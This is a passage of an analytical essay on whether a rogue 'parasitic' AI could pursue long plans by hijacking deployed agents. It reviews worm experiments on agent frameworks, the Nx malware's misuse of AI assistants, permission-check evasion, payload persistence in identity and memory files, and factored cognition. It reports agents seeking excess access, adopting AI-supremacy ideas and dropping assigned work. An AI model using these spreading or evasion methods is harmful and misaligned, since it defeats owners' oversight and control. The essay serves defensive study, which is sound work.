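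If a graphics processor rents for $3 an hour, $2,000 a day would pay for about 28 of them around the clock. The rogue AI could run an open-weight model on these and would then no longer depend entirely on hijacked agents. But 28 processors are far too few to train a model that competes with the best.

Even together, the four agents can't make a single payment of $50,000, pay a new supplier, open the payroll database or move a box in the warehouse. They could still spend $50,000 over 25 days if nobody intervened, because the daily cap doesn't limit total spending. The mail agent could also ask a human colleague for the payroll records in the manager's name, and the colleague would become the confused deputy if they sent them.

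The same four sets of permissions allow less when the agents have fewer ways to pass information to each other. Suppose there is no wiki, but the cloud agent automatically runs whatever the coding agent puts in the repository. The hidden program would still start, but the payments agent wouldn't be told to buy more credit and the mail agent wouldn't be told what to write to finance. What a channel can carry also matters. If the cloud agent can create an access key and post it on the wiki, any host with a suitable tool can use the servers directly, and the parasite may keep that access even after someone shuts down the cloud agent.

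*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) shows how to calculate this kind of combined reach. Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second can read. If two agents can message each other, he draws arrows both ways, since even a reply can carry an injection. He then keeps only the arrows that span a large enough distance within the organisation.

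Parisel measures distance by arranging the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0 and, say, its departments at depth 1. If the smallest unit containing two different resources is at depth *D*, their distance is 2⁻⁽²ᴰ⁺¹⁾ multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. Resources in different departments are therefore at least 1/2 apart, while resources in the same department are at most 1/4 apart. For each arrow, he takes the longest distance between what the first agent can write and what the second can read, or between any of their actions if they message directly. A company that sets the threshold at 1/2 would keep only the arrows that span departments. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes everything that other agents along the remaining arrows can do.

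This is closer to a worst case than a prediction. Parisel notes that a path between two agents doesn't prove that one can command the other. A parasite would still have to infect or deceive each agent along that path.

### Infecting a real agent framework

How often that works depends on the agents. *AgentWorm*, first released as *ClawWorm*, tested it on unmodified copies of OpenClaw in an isolated network, with simulated chat channels between them. The study ran 50 trials for each combination of five models, three infection routes and three kinds of malicious task, for a total of 2,250. A trial counted as a success only if the payload stayed in the new host's configuration file, ran after a restart and spread through a later reply.

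The attack succeeded in 63% of trials, with rates from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Malicious skills were the most effective route, at 82%. These rates include up to three attempts per target. Retrying raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate from 54% to 78%. If a plan needed three particular agents and the parasite had an independent 63% chance with each, it would get all three only 25% of the time.

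Once inside, the worm had all of the host's tool privileges, so it could run commands on the computer and access files and the network. One of the three test tasks collected information about the machine, and another wasted its computing power. The third fetched instructions from a web address, so whoever controlled the address could change the task without reinfecting the host. The third task is the most relevant to a parasite with an open-ended goal, although in the experiment the new instructions would come from a human attacker, not from other hosts.

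When the researchers restricted or disabled OpenClaw's ability to run commands, none of the malicious tasks ran. But the payload still established itself in 75% of trials and spread in 70%, because OpenClaw has separate tools for changing files and sending messages. A host that spreads the payload without running the malicious tasks is a carrier of the kind Matsuoka described. OpenClaw's sandbox, which discards any file changes at the end of the session, stopped the infection in every trial.

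Hardly anyone seems to use these controls. The researchers found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, of which three restricted commands and none turned on the sandbox. Many owners had thought about security, since 29 of the 36 users' backup files required a login, but a login doesn't stop a payload that arrives in a message to an agent already logged in. People who publish their configuration files may be more careless than average, so owners in general may use these controls more often. The researchers also expect a real worm to spread more slowly than theirs, because real channels carry more distracting messages and humans might notice an odd request.

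### When malware borrowed AI assistants

Criminals have already tried to use other people's AI tools on a large scale. In August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a set of tools for building software. According to *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, the malware copied passwords and access tokens from victims' machines. It also looked for AI command-line assistants, which are agents run from a text terminal, and prompted them to find sensitive files.

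The Nx attack differs from a parasitic AI because ordinary malware directed the AI assistants. The malware was already running on the victim's machine, so it used the assistants mainly to judge which files might be valuable, and the victim paid for that use.

About half the victims had at least one of the AI assistants, but the assistants were not very good at finding secrets. Nearly a quarter of interactions with Anthropic's Claude ended in a refusal, and nearly a quarter of those with Google's Gemini failed because the tool wouldn't look outside its working folder. Other assistants had run out of credit or lacked valid credentials, and many searched only Nx's own folder, returning 14 or 15 harmless files. The AI search stole data in under a quarter of cases. In Wiz's sample, it produced more than 20,000 files, which together contained fewer than 100 unique working secrets, while the attack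 as a whole leaked more than 2,000.

The attacker changed the instructions at least twice, and one new wording made models more likely to refuse. A parasite couldn't assume that every host it reached would do useful work, even on a task as simple as looking for files. But the assistants were 2025 models, and their successors are more capable, so failures caused by poor searching would probably be rarer now.

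### What deployed agents may do

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides the best broad evidence on deployed agents' tools. Stein collected 177,436 public tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software, and sorted them into tools for reading data, analysing it and taking action. Action tools' share of usage rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, mostly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a computer.

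Software tools made up 67% of the collection and 90% of downloads. Most action tools were for medium-stakes work, such as editing files, but some could make financial transactions, and this use was growing quickly. Stein estimated usage from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever used a tool. The collection was also public, so it left out tools that companies build for themselves.

Users of Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, seem to give it a lot of freedom. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed. As of June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a standing rule that allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. A parasite in one of these agents could do most of what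 the programmer can do at the keyboard.

### How the limit grows and shrinks

A host's permissions may grow after infection, most quickly through new credentials. In the Nx attack, the first wave of malware exposed secrets belonging to more than 1,700 users. The attacker then used stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public, in at least 480 accounts, and Wiz found thousands more working credentials in those repositories. A human attacker did this with a script, but a capable coding agent could carry out every step. OpenAI's agents also used credentials they found during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

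Agents sometimes try to use more access than a task requires, even without a parasite telling them to. Anthropic describes a case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control before an automated check blocked it. A parasite in that host could have hidden its own request for administrator access among mistakes like this one.

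*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes determining an agent's permissions separately for each task and withholding all others. It argues that a credential the agent never receives can't be misused, however capable the agent becomes. This is true of that credential, but the agent may find another one for the same system, or get help from a host whose task legitimately includes the missing permission. The proposal would work much better if a company applied it to every agent that shares a channel, because those agents would have fewer spare permissions to borrow.

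*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends limiting agents' access to what the current task needs, and requiring explicit authorisation before that access grows. How well authorisation works depends on who or what checks the requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, without warning them, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. Those who had already answered 50 or more requests caught about 5% of these commands. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

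If a parasite needed five such approvals and each check were independent, human reviewers would grant all five about 48% of the time, and auto mode would do so about once in 62,000 attempts. The auto mode figure is certainly too optimistic, because a classifier that misses one disguised command will probably miss similar ones. Anthropic was also testing its own product, although in a separate evaluation by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, all 720 prompt injection attempts failed against three Claude models in auto mode.

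Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but wants more independent confirmation. He worries that an agent could follow a project's instructions and install an ordinary-looking package that turns out to be malicious. An automated check would have to detect the danger in a step that programmers take every day. Many of a parasite's requests would look like this, far more than would resemble the obviously dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

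Permissions can also disappear quickly. More than a day after GitHub removed the repositories containing the Nx victims' secrets, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. GitHub then began revoking them, and the share fell to about 5%. A parasite that relied on those tokens would have lost nearly all of its new access within days. Victims were slower to react. When Wiz contacted more than 50 affected organisations, the vast majority said they had seen no earlier sign of the attack. Tokens that expire quickly would help in such cases, because access ends even if the owner never notices anything.

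### Paying for thought

A host's permissions include its inference budget, the amount of model use its owner has paid for or allowed. Even an agent with access to every system in a company is no use to a hijacker once the agent's credit has run out, as the Nx attacker found with some victims.

Extensive planning is also easier to detect because it uses more tokens. Suppose an agent normally uses 500,000 tokens a day, and a parasite's planning needs another million. If one host did all the planning, its usage would triple, and an owner who looked at the bill would probably ask why. If a hundred hosts shared the work equally, each would use only 2% more, which an owner could easily mistake for a busy day.

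But sharing the planning has drawbacks. If each host must first spend 5,000 of its 10,000 extra tokens reading the payload and the latest notes, the hundred hosts would do only half as much planning as the single host, in pieces of 5,000 tokens that may be too small for a difficult problem. An AI company could also see a pattern across many customers' accounts that no individual owner could see, though how easily depends on how closely it monitors usage.

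Owners can tighten the limit without having to recognise an attack. Willison advises giving coding agents credentials only for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief can't run up an enormous bill. These limits would also restrict a parasite that used the accounts to rent servers.

### Permissions that hosts rarely hold

Ordinary office and coding agents can read, write, send messages and run programs, but they rarely control physical equipment such as laboratory robots, vehicles or power stations. A coding agent may be able to rent a few servers, but very few can commit enough computing to train a leading model. Usually only a named person has the authority to sign a contract, open a bank account or approve a large transfer, even if an agent prepares the documents.

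Adding hosts helps much less when very few agents hold a permission. Three hundred random hosts are very likely to include at least one with a permission that 1% of agents hold, but if only one agent in ten thousand holds it, the chance falls to 3%. If no agent holds it, the parasite would have to persuade a person who does, and more hosts would help only by giving it more people to ask.

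## Memory between sessions: what survives and what changes

The third premise of the ceiling argument is that a parasitic AI keeps nothing between sessions except what a host has written down. This is true of today's agents, but it severely limits what a parasite can accomplish only if a long plan needs things that notes fail to preserve.

### Four things a session can lose

When a session ends, a host may lose facts, the goal, the reasons behind the plan, and know-how that it never wrote down. The mail agent from the company example might spend a session learning how the finance department approves spending on cloud servers, then lose that knowledge because it kept no notes.

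The AI's notes now contain some facts, such as which accountant approves the bills and that she checks them on Fridays. Notes preserve facts like these very well, because one line is enough to record each one and a different model can use it as easily as the model that wrote it. The main danger is that a note goes out of date, for example when the accountant changes jobs.

The goal, to keep a program running, also fits in one line. Notes preserve a short goal like this better than a broad one that each host has to interpret.

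Reasons are harder to preserve. For example, the agent may have decided not to write to a colleague because he asked an awkward question last time. If the notes record only that it decided not to write to him, a later host can't tell whether the decision still applies when he goes on holiday. The agent could write down its reasons, but it would have to guess which ones a later host will need.

Notes are worst at preserving know-how. After reading 200 of the manager's emails, the agent may be able to imitate her style closely, but a note such as "short sentences, no greeting" captures only a little of that skill. The next host can recover most of it, but has to reread the emails to do so. General skills, such as programming, need no notes because they are in the model's weights.

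Forgetting therefore does the most harm when a plan depends on judgement built up over many attempts, as in the long debugging tasks METR uses as its model of difficult work, and little harm when the plan consists of a goal and a list of facts.

### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known defence of written memory in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook and sets off. Another person, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

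If a memory doesn't have to be inside the thing that uses it, a parasitic AI's notes could be its memory in the full sense, even though they are stored on other people's computers.

However, Clark and Chalmers did not think that every written record counts. Otto's notebook qualifies partly because he always has it with him and accepts its contents without checking them. He is also the only person who edits it. A parasite can't rely on its notes being trusted or left unedited. A host may read the payload in its own files and decide that it is malicious. The owner can delete those files, and other agents may be able to change them, which would let them forge notes.

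Otto is also the same person from day to day. He wrote the entries himself, for purposes he still has, and he knows what his abbreviations mean. The next reader of a parasite's notes may be a different model, with a different owner who has just given it an unrelated task, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

### What forgetting can't rule out

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that forgetting sets a hard limit. A deterministic model that can read only a limited amount of text is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Such a machine can't, for example, check whether the brackets match in an arbitrarily long formula, because the formula can have more open brackets than the machine can keep track of.

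Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an external memory removes this restriction. He connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a read-write memory without changing the model's weights. In each cycle, simple software fetched a prompt from the memory, gave it to the model, and stored the values in the model's answer, including which prompt to fetch next. The prompts made the system imitate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any computer program. The machine he chose has only 15 states and two symbols, so the model had to respond correctly to at most 30 situations.

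One objection to the earlier result is that the software around the model did some of the computing. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) accept that this weakens the result, and they remove the extra software in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. Their procedure adds each new piece of output to the end of a growing text and moves the model's window along it. With a single system prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules needed to imitate the same machine. The growing text still acts as a memory much larger than the window.

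A series of sessions that share only notes can therefore compute anything that a computer can, if the notes have enough room and every step is correct. In practice, some steps go wrong. If each step were 99.9% reliable, a thousand steps would all succeed 37% of the time, and ten thousand would all succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. A system can check its work, but checking takes more steps. Schuurmans' system was also very inefficient as a computer, because it needed a full call to a model with 540 billion weights to write a single 0 or 1.

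So forgetting makes a parasite less reliable, slower and more expensive to run, but doesn't limit what it could compute in principle. The result shows only that the parasite could run any strategy, and someone would still have to think of a good one.

### Ideas that spread through a coding team

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed tests of how well a payload survives forgetting in *Mind Viruses*. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it on. They had a language model rewrite payloads over several generations and kept those that spread best. Some payloads carried an ideology, such as concern for whales or the supremacy of AI over humans, and others were instructions to take a specific action.

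In one setting, six agents worked on a shared software project for 30 turns each. One began with the payload in its standing instructions and could only send messages. At the end, the researchers warned the other five that they were about to lose their context and gave them a last chance to write in their private memory files. They counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology.

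Harmless ideologies spread in nearly all the models tested. In one run, agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped work on their project, wrote software for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, although they had no email access. The ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

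Infected agents wrote manifestos and scripts to preserve the ideology more often than they did anything dangerous. They went as far as sending a command to their cloud hosting service in only one of 20 trials with the AI supremacy ideology. Some agents also discussed isolating or "purging" colleagues who had not joined.

Most of this spread depended on the first agent, which kept sending messages throughout. When it could reach only one colleague, and that colleague had to pass the ideologies on to the other four, the ideologies rarely spread further. A parasite that needs a persistent advocate in every group would have trouble spreading through long chains of hosts.

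### A chain of agents with no shared past

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a chain in which no agent could remember an earlier conversation. An agent carrying the payload exchanged messages with a newcomer for ten turns each, and then both lost their context. If the payload was now in the newcomer's files, the newcomer started a new session with only those files and met another newcomer. Each such handover is called a hop.

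The agents started with two files modelled on OpenClaw's. One was an empty memory file, which an agent had to open to read. The other was an identity file, which the harness copied into the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every session. Agents could edit both files.

The table shows the results for four payloads that each called for an action: advertising a cryptocurrency in a text file, secretly marking other people's code, deleting a user's files, and installing software from an unknown source.

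| Where the host kept the payload | Share of infected hosts | Infected the next agent | Failed because of the host | Failed because of the newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files only | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

At 55%, a payload can keep spreading if each host meets at least two newcomers on average, compared with about six at 17%.

Most of the gap comes from how often hosts made a proper attempt. They did so 77% of the time when the payload was in the identity file and 32% of the time when it was in other files. Among hosts that tried, success rates were much closer, at about 71% for the identity file and 55% for other files. A note in an ordinary file often has no effect because the next session's host doesn't read it or gives it little weight.

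These figures give a rough measure of how much losing context would slow a plan. A plan that needed five productive sessions would take six or seven sessions on average if 77% of sessions were productive, and nearly 16 if 32% were. An unproductive session delays the plan but doesn't end it, because the file is still there next time. But the hosts in this experiment only had to pass on a text and perhaps run a command, and carrying out a strategy would require more of them.

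### Refusals and distractions

The chain's results varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the payload in its identity file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, although less so when its identity file was blank. GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as vulnerable to the action payloads as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A more capable model is therefore not always safer, and a model could delete a rogue AI's notes even if they had worked on a different model.

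Infection rates also fell when the researchers gave the agents coding tasks, mainly because infected agents focused on the project files and failed to pass the payload on. This matters because real hosts nearly always have a job to do for someone else. Agents with no task and a blank identity file were the most vulnerable.

A one-paragraph warning gave agents almost complete protection. It told them that self-spreading ideas exist and to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. Some protected agents persuaded infected ones to clean up their identity files. The researchers then tried to evolve payloads that could overcome the warning in Claude Haiku 4.5. After 15 generations and more than 150 payloads, none had spread beyond one hop.

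The warning works well because these payloads have to include an open request for copies. On rare occasions, a protected agent still carried out the requested action but refused to spread the payload. The warning might therefore be less effective against a parasite that has already reached the hosts it needs and only has to get them to continue a plan. Papadopoulos and colleagues didn't test this case. They acknowledge that a more sophisticated payload might get past the warning, but they expect that rewording the warning slightly would restore the protection.

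Payloads did much worse when they had to spread through public posts. The test used a private imitation of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, filled with posts by six other agents. For a payload to spread, a new agent had to read an infected post, save the payload, lose its context, and then write a post that infected another agent. Some payloads infected the first agent, but none infected a second, even when the requested action was only to write a harmless sentence in a file. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and they diluted the payload when they wrote their own posts. For example, one agent turned instructions for welcoming newcomers into a reflection on whether it was a thing or a process.

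The researchers had some success only when they used an installation script to replace the agent's identity file with a complete infected one, instead of relying on the agents to copy anything. The resulting posts infected another agent about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash, 5% with GPT-5.4, and never with Claude Haiku 4.5.

The evidence from the real Moltbook was similar. Among 1.4 million posts up to 18 March 2026, the researchers identified about 2,000 as attempts to spread something like a mind virus. Nearly every campaign depended on a few accounts and faded when they stopped posting. The partial exception was a mock religion called Crustafarianism, which attracted more independent posts, though human interest may explain some of them.

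All these experiments were simpler than real deployments. The agents started with little to do, could rewrite their own standing instructions, and had ten turns to talk to a stranger. Most of these conditions favour the payload. But the researchers evolved their payloads mainly for two fairly small models and did not use known jailbreaking techniques, so a determined attacker might do better.

### Why copies drift

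A payload can survive many hops while its goal disappears. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the six ideologies they had bred for the coding team through the chain. Three were still spreading after ten hops, but when the researchers questioned the infected agents, they found little of the original ideology, and less with each hop. Even some payloads bred for the chain kept infecting new agents at the same rate while their ideology faded.

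One message about American dominance became one about agents' dependence on the computers they run on. Another began as a demand for AI rights and ended as a general promise that agents would take each other seriously.

This drift had two main causes. Agents combined the payload with what was already in their identity files, so its tone and aims moved towards those of an ordinary helpful assistant. They also retold it in their own words, and each retelling tended to make it shorter and more agreeable.

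Small losses add up quickly. If each of a plan's ten essential details has a 95% chance of surviving a retelling, the chance that all ten survive is 60% after one retelling and 8% after five.

Exact copying avoids this because it leaves nothing to interpret. The most stable payloads included an instruction for hosts to copy them word for word, and their infection rates stayed roughly constant from hop to hop. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare them to quines, programs that print their own source code.

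To see how long this stability lasts, the researchers ran the four action payloads for 20 hops, with 20 meetings at each hop. They deleted every file except the identity file between sessions. All four payloads reached the last hop. Most surviving copies of the file-deleting and code-marking payloads were identical to the original. The other two payloads changed considerably. Copies of the cryptocurrency advertisement split into two groups, one fairly close to the original and one that no longer resembled it.

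Twenty meetings per hop gave each payload many chances to survive. A single line of handovers, each with a 55% chance of success, would last 20 hops only about six times in a million. A parasite's plan is therefore much more likely to survive if many hosts hold it than if it passes along a single line, although more copies also mean more versions of it.

In a further test, some of the changed copies spread better than the originals. They had acquired softer wording, for example, or the names of agents that had supposedly vouched for them. One version of the advertisement included permission for future readers to rewrite or abandon it. The chain selected copies for how well they spread, regardless of whether they still served the original purpose, so a parasite that evolved this way could become more infectious but less able to achieve anything.

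Exact copying protects a short, fixed text, but a strategy has to change with events. A perfect copy of Måløy's original Word document, for example, would have been useless after Microsoft's first fix. A parasite could copy its goal exactly and keep its current plan in separate notes that hosts revise, much as agents do on software projects that take many sessions. This would keep the goal fairly safe from drift, but the plan could still drift because each host would have to interpret the latest notes and decide whether they still served the goal.

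### Worms that live in memory files

Two other studies from 2026 tested payloads that persist in agents' files. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the payload spread through ordinary documents that users exchanged, though their personal assistants never contacted each other. It moved from a document into an assistant's memory file, then into the next document that the assistant wrote. The researchers simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people whose assistants all ran on OpenClaw.

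Assistants stored the goal more often than the instructions for spreading it. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants stored the goal, but only 71% also stored enough of the instructions to continue the spread. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 38% and 32%. Assistants often kept the goal and reworded the rest. This supports the idea that notes preserve goals well, although these goals were short statements, such as a preference for a brand of drink or an order to run certain software.

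In these tests, the assistants only had to remember to send each new document to a service run by the attacker, which inserted a clean copy of the whole payload. Keeping a master copy outside the hosts solved most of the drift problem, but an owner who blocked connections to unknown services would have stopped this method.

A version without the service, tested with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, infected 21% of assistants. The payload reached a first assistant in 38% of runs, a second hop in 30%, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%. With the service, it reached a fourth hop in 24% to 76% of runs, depending on the model. The comparison is only rough because the runs with the service used other models and a looser definition of infection.

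Most of the losses without the service happened because assistants left the payload out of new documents, while bad paraphrasing caused fewer. Hosts in the chain experiment also often failed to mention the payload at all. Hosts may therefore neglect a parasite's plan more often than they misunderstand it.

A payload can also outlast the memory of every host it has infected. In one larger simulation with 30 people, a single document kept infecting new assistants for 41 time steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections. Some lines of infection stopped for more than 20 steps and then resumed when someone opened an old file. Wiping one assistant's memory would not have ended these outbreaks, because the next infected document could reinfect it.

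*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* examines files that agents read on a schedule. Many agents have a "heartbeat", a regular wake-up at which the harness loads a file of pending tasks and prompts the model to check whether any need attention. A payload in that file re-enters the context window at every wake-up. In isolated tests, the payload spread across three hops within each of three agent frameworks, and across three hops in a chain that crossed between frameworks.

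The researchers also evolved payloads that kept their meaning when summarised, a partial alternative to exact copying. They withheld the payloads and detailed measurements while the frameworks' developers worked on fixes. The two models they compared, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the payloads' instructions every time, but both are old, and the results from Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that some newer models would not.

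Together, the chain experiment and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* suggest that automatic loading matters most, and that a text has even more influence if it looks like a current request. Their results appear to conflict because they compared different kinds of file. In the chain, the system prompt was by far the best place for a payload, but the alternatives were files that the host had to open for itself. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* compared two kinds of file that the harness loads, and found that models obeyed a payload more often when the harness presented it as part of the user's message than when it was in the system prompt.

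### What agents remember in late 2026

The premise about memory best describes an assistant that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, and fewer agents now work that way. SpaceXAI launched Grok Bot in August 2026, and Meta launched Muse in September. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes both as always-on personal agents that persist across sessions and read and write files for their users, though it did not test their safeguards. A parasite in such an agent can use the developer's built-in way of keeping notes instead of inventing its own.

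Scheduled wake-ups, or heartbeats, remove another obstacle to long plans, many of which consist largely of waiting. A plan to check something again on Friday used to depend on a user who happened to start the right kind of session that day. With a heartbeat, the harness starts the session.

Context compaction, in which an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space, lets the agent continue a task for much longer but also makes it forget things in the middle of a session. Because the summary is written for the owner's task, it may well omit the rogue AI's half-finished reasoning. A payload in a file that the harness loads afresh would be more likely to survive than one that exists only in the conversation, but the hijacked agent could still lose its reasons for the current plan.

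Longer context windows reduce the number of handovers. In 2023, Schuurmans gave 4,096 tokens as a typical limit. DeepSeek's 2026 technical report on its V4 models describes contexts of a million tokens. Reading three million tokens would fill more than 700 of the older windows but only three of the newer ones. However, a parasite has to share that space with its host's real work, and Papadopoulos and colleagues did not test whether a payload keeps its influence among hundreds of thousands of unrelated words.

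Developers can also stop an agent from editing its own standing instructions. A payload then has to stay in the agent's other files, where it spread only 17% of the time in the chain. A harness can also check new memories before saving them. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier that looked for instructions from someone other than the user caught every infected memory from the main attack, but wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. OpenClaw does not screen memories by default. The defence in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* stops the harness from reloading files that untrusted text may have influenced. It blocked every attack the researchers tried on the one framework where they tested it.

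These defences are possible because a parasite has to keep its memory in places that owners can inspect. If its hosts record the goal, the plan and the reasons for each decision, the next host can continue the work more easily, but an owner who opens the file can read the whole plan. If they record only a short goal, the file looks less suspicious, but each new host has to work out the rest again.

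## Long reasoning cut into short sessions

A long-horizon strategy doesn't need a continuous mind if workers who each see a small part of a problem and remember nothing can together do what would take one person weeks. In that case, the last premise of the ceiling argument fails. AI safety researchers were already studying whether such workers could do this in 2018, but for a different purpose. They hoped to build capable AI systems out of many small pieces of reasoning, partly because it is much easier to collect examples of what a person does in ten minutes than in ten years.

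### Factored cognition and HCH

The researchers called their approach factored cognition, which means splitting a difficult intellectual task into smaller tasks, and splitting those again, until each one is easy. The small tasks should be self-contained, so that someone can do one without knowing what it is for. For example, a person could solve an equation from a physics problem without knowing that the problem existed. Most human teams don't separate tasks this strictly. An engineer who designs brakes for a car knows that they are for a car.

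Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an unlimited version of this idea in *Humans Consulting HCH*. He imagined a person consulting a machine that answers questions exactly as that same person would. The imitated person can consult such a machine too, and so on without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", an acronym that is recursive like the process it names.

Suppose someone asks the person at the top whether a town should build a flood wall. She might ask one copy of herself how often the river floods, another what the wall would cost, and a third how much damage it would prevent. Each copy sees only its own question and can ask three more copies questions of its own. If each person has only ten minutes to think, a tree with ten levels has 29,524 people who think for a total of about 4,900 hours.

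Nobody can build the perfect imitation of a person that HCH assumes, but separate sessions of one AI model resemble HCH quite closely, since each starts from the same weights and sees only the text it receives. The universality result shows that such sessions could in principle carry out any computation. It is harder to know whether they could also come up with the ideas a task requires, and how much computation that would take.

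### The Ramanujan objection

Some ideas seem to come only to a person who has spent years with a subject. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection with a story about the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. A friend read him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as those to its right. The goal is to find that house's number and *n*.

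The answer is house 204 on a street of 288. Ramanujan instead gave a continued fraction, a number written as fractions nested inside one another, which solved the puzzle for streets of any length. He told his friend that he had known the form of the answer as soon as he heard the problem. The post expresses doubt that people who break their reasoning into explicit steps could reproduce an intuition like this.

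One commenter replied that the intuition is less mysterious than it looks. If the house is number *x*, the puzzle requires *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which rearranges to (2*n* + 1)² − 8*x*² = 1. This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians have long solved with continued fractions, and an experienced mathematician might spot the connection within a minute. The commenter also cited the mathematician Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and believes Ramanujan worked out every step. In a famous story, Ramanujan remarked from his hospital bed that 1729 is the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two different ways, but he had written this in a notebook years before.

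This reply answers only part of the objection. Anyone can follow the steps once they are written down, but someone first has to see which step to take, and the commenter attributes that skill to hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. A person can't acquire it in ten minutes. A model, however, has something similar in its weights, and it starts every session with whatever it learned about Pell's equation in training. The objection is therefore weakest for established subjects like mathematics and programming, and strongest for information that could not have been in its training data, such as how the people in a particular company treat each other.

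Another suggestion in the discussion of *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* is that HCH could work out how a mind like Ramanujan's operates and then copy its methods. The commenter who raised this thought it plausible, but said it might take a very large amount of computation, which would grow much faster than the amount of thinking HCH has to reproduce. A rogue AI running on small amounts of other people's computing could hardly do this.

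The post concedes that explicit steps are good enough for checking, since later mathematicians have verified most of Ramanujan's claims. A group could therefore use an idea that only one of its members could come up with. This helps a lot in mathematics, where a proof is valid no matter who found it, but much less with a hunch about whether an accountant is becoming suspicious.

### Ten minutes each

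Ought, a research organisation, tried a version of factored cognition with people. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes how programmers took turns on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both an insight and a working program. Each player worked for ten minutes in a shared document and code editor, then handed over to someone who had never seen the problem. The organisers estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

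Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so many problems got about as much time as one person would have needed. But the time was spread unevenly, and only 25 problems had a chain of more than five people.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem and failed. A mistake in one line of their program was still there when the last player finished. Each player had ten minutes, which was too short to understand both the problem and the code, so they built on what the previous players had left. On another problem, the players' answer was off by about one part in a hundred million, which Project Euler counts as wrong.

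One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole turn reading it. The participant made the most progress when the notes described a small, separate task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Some players spent their turns tidying the notes for the next player.

More explanation can sometimes make results worse, though. In the discussion of the experiment, one of its organisers mentions *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, a study in which people passed on strategies for using a tool. Those who also received a theory of why the tool worked sometimes did worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon. A parasite that recorded the reasons for its plan could similarly lead later hosts to stick with a mistaken theory.

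Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players. They didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone, and the difficulty may have come from the choice of problems, the software or the players' lack of practice. A model reads ten pages in seconds, so a host would lose much less time to reading than the human players did. The 41-person chain is more worrying for a parasite, because a host that trusts its notes can inherit a mistake as easily as a person can.

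### A million moves without a mistake

When each step is 99% reliable and nobody corrects mistakes, a task of 100 dependent steps succeeds only 37% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how much correction can help.

The test used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Earlier tests had found that leading models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

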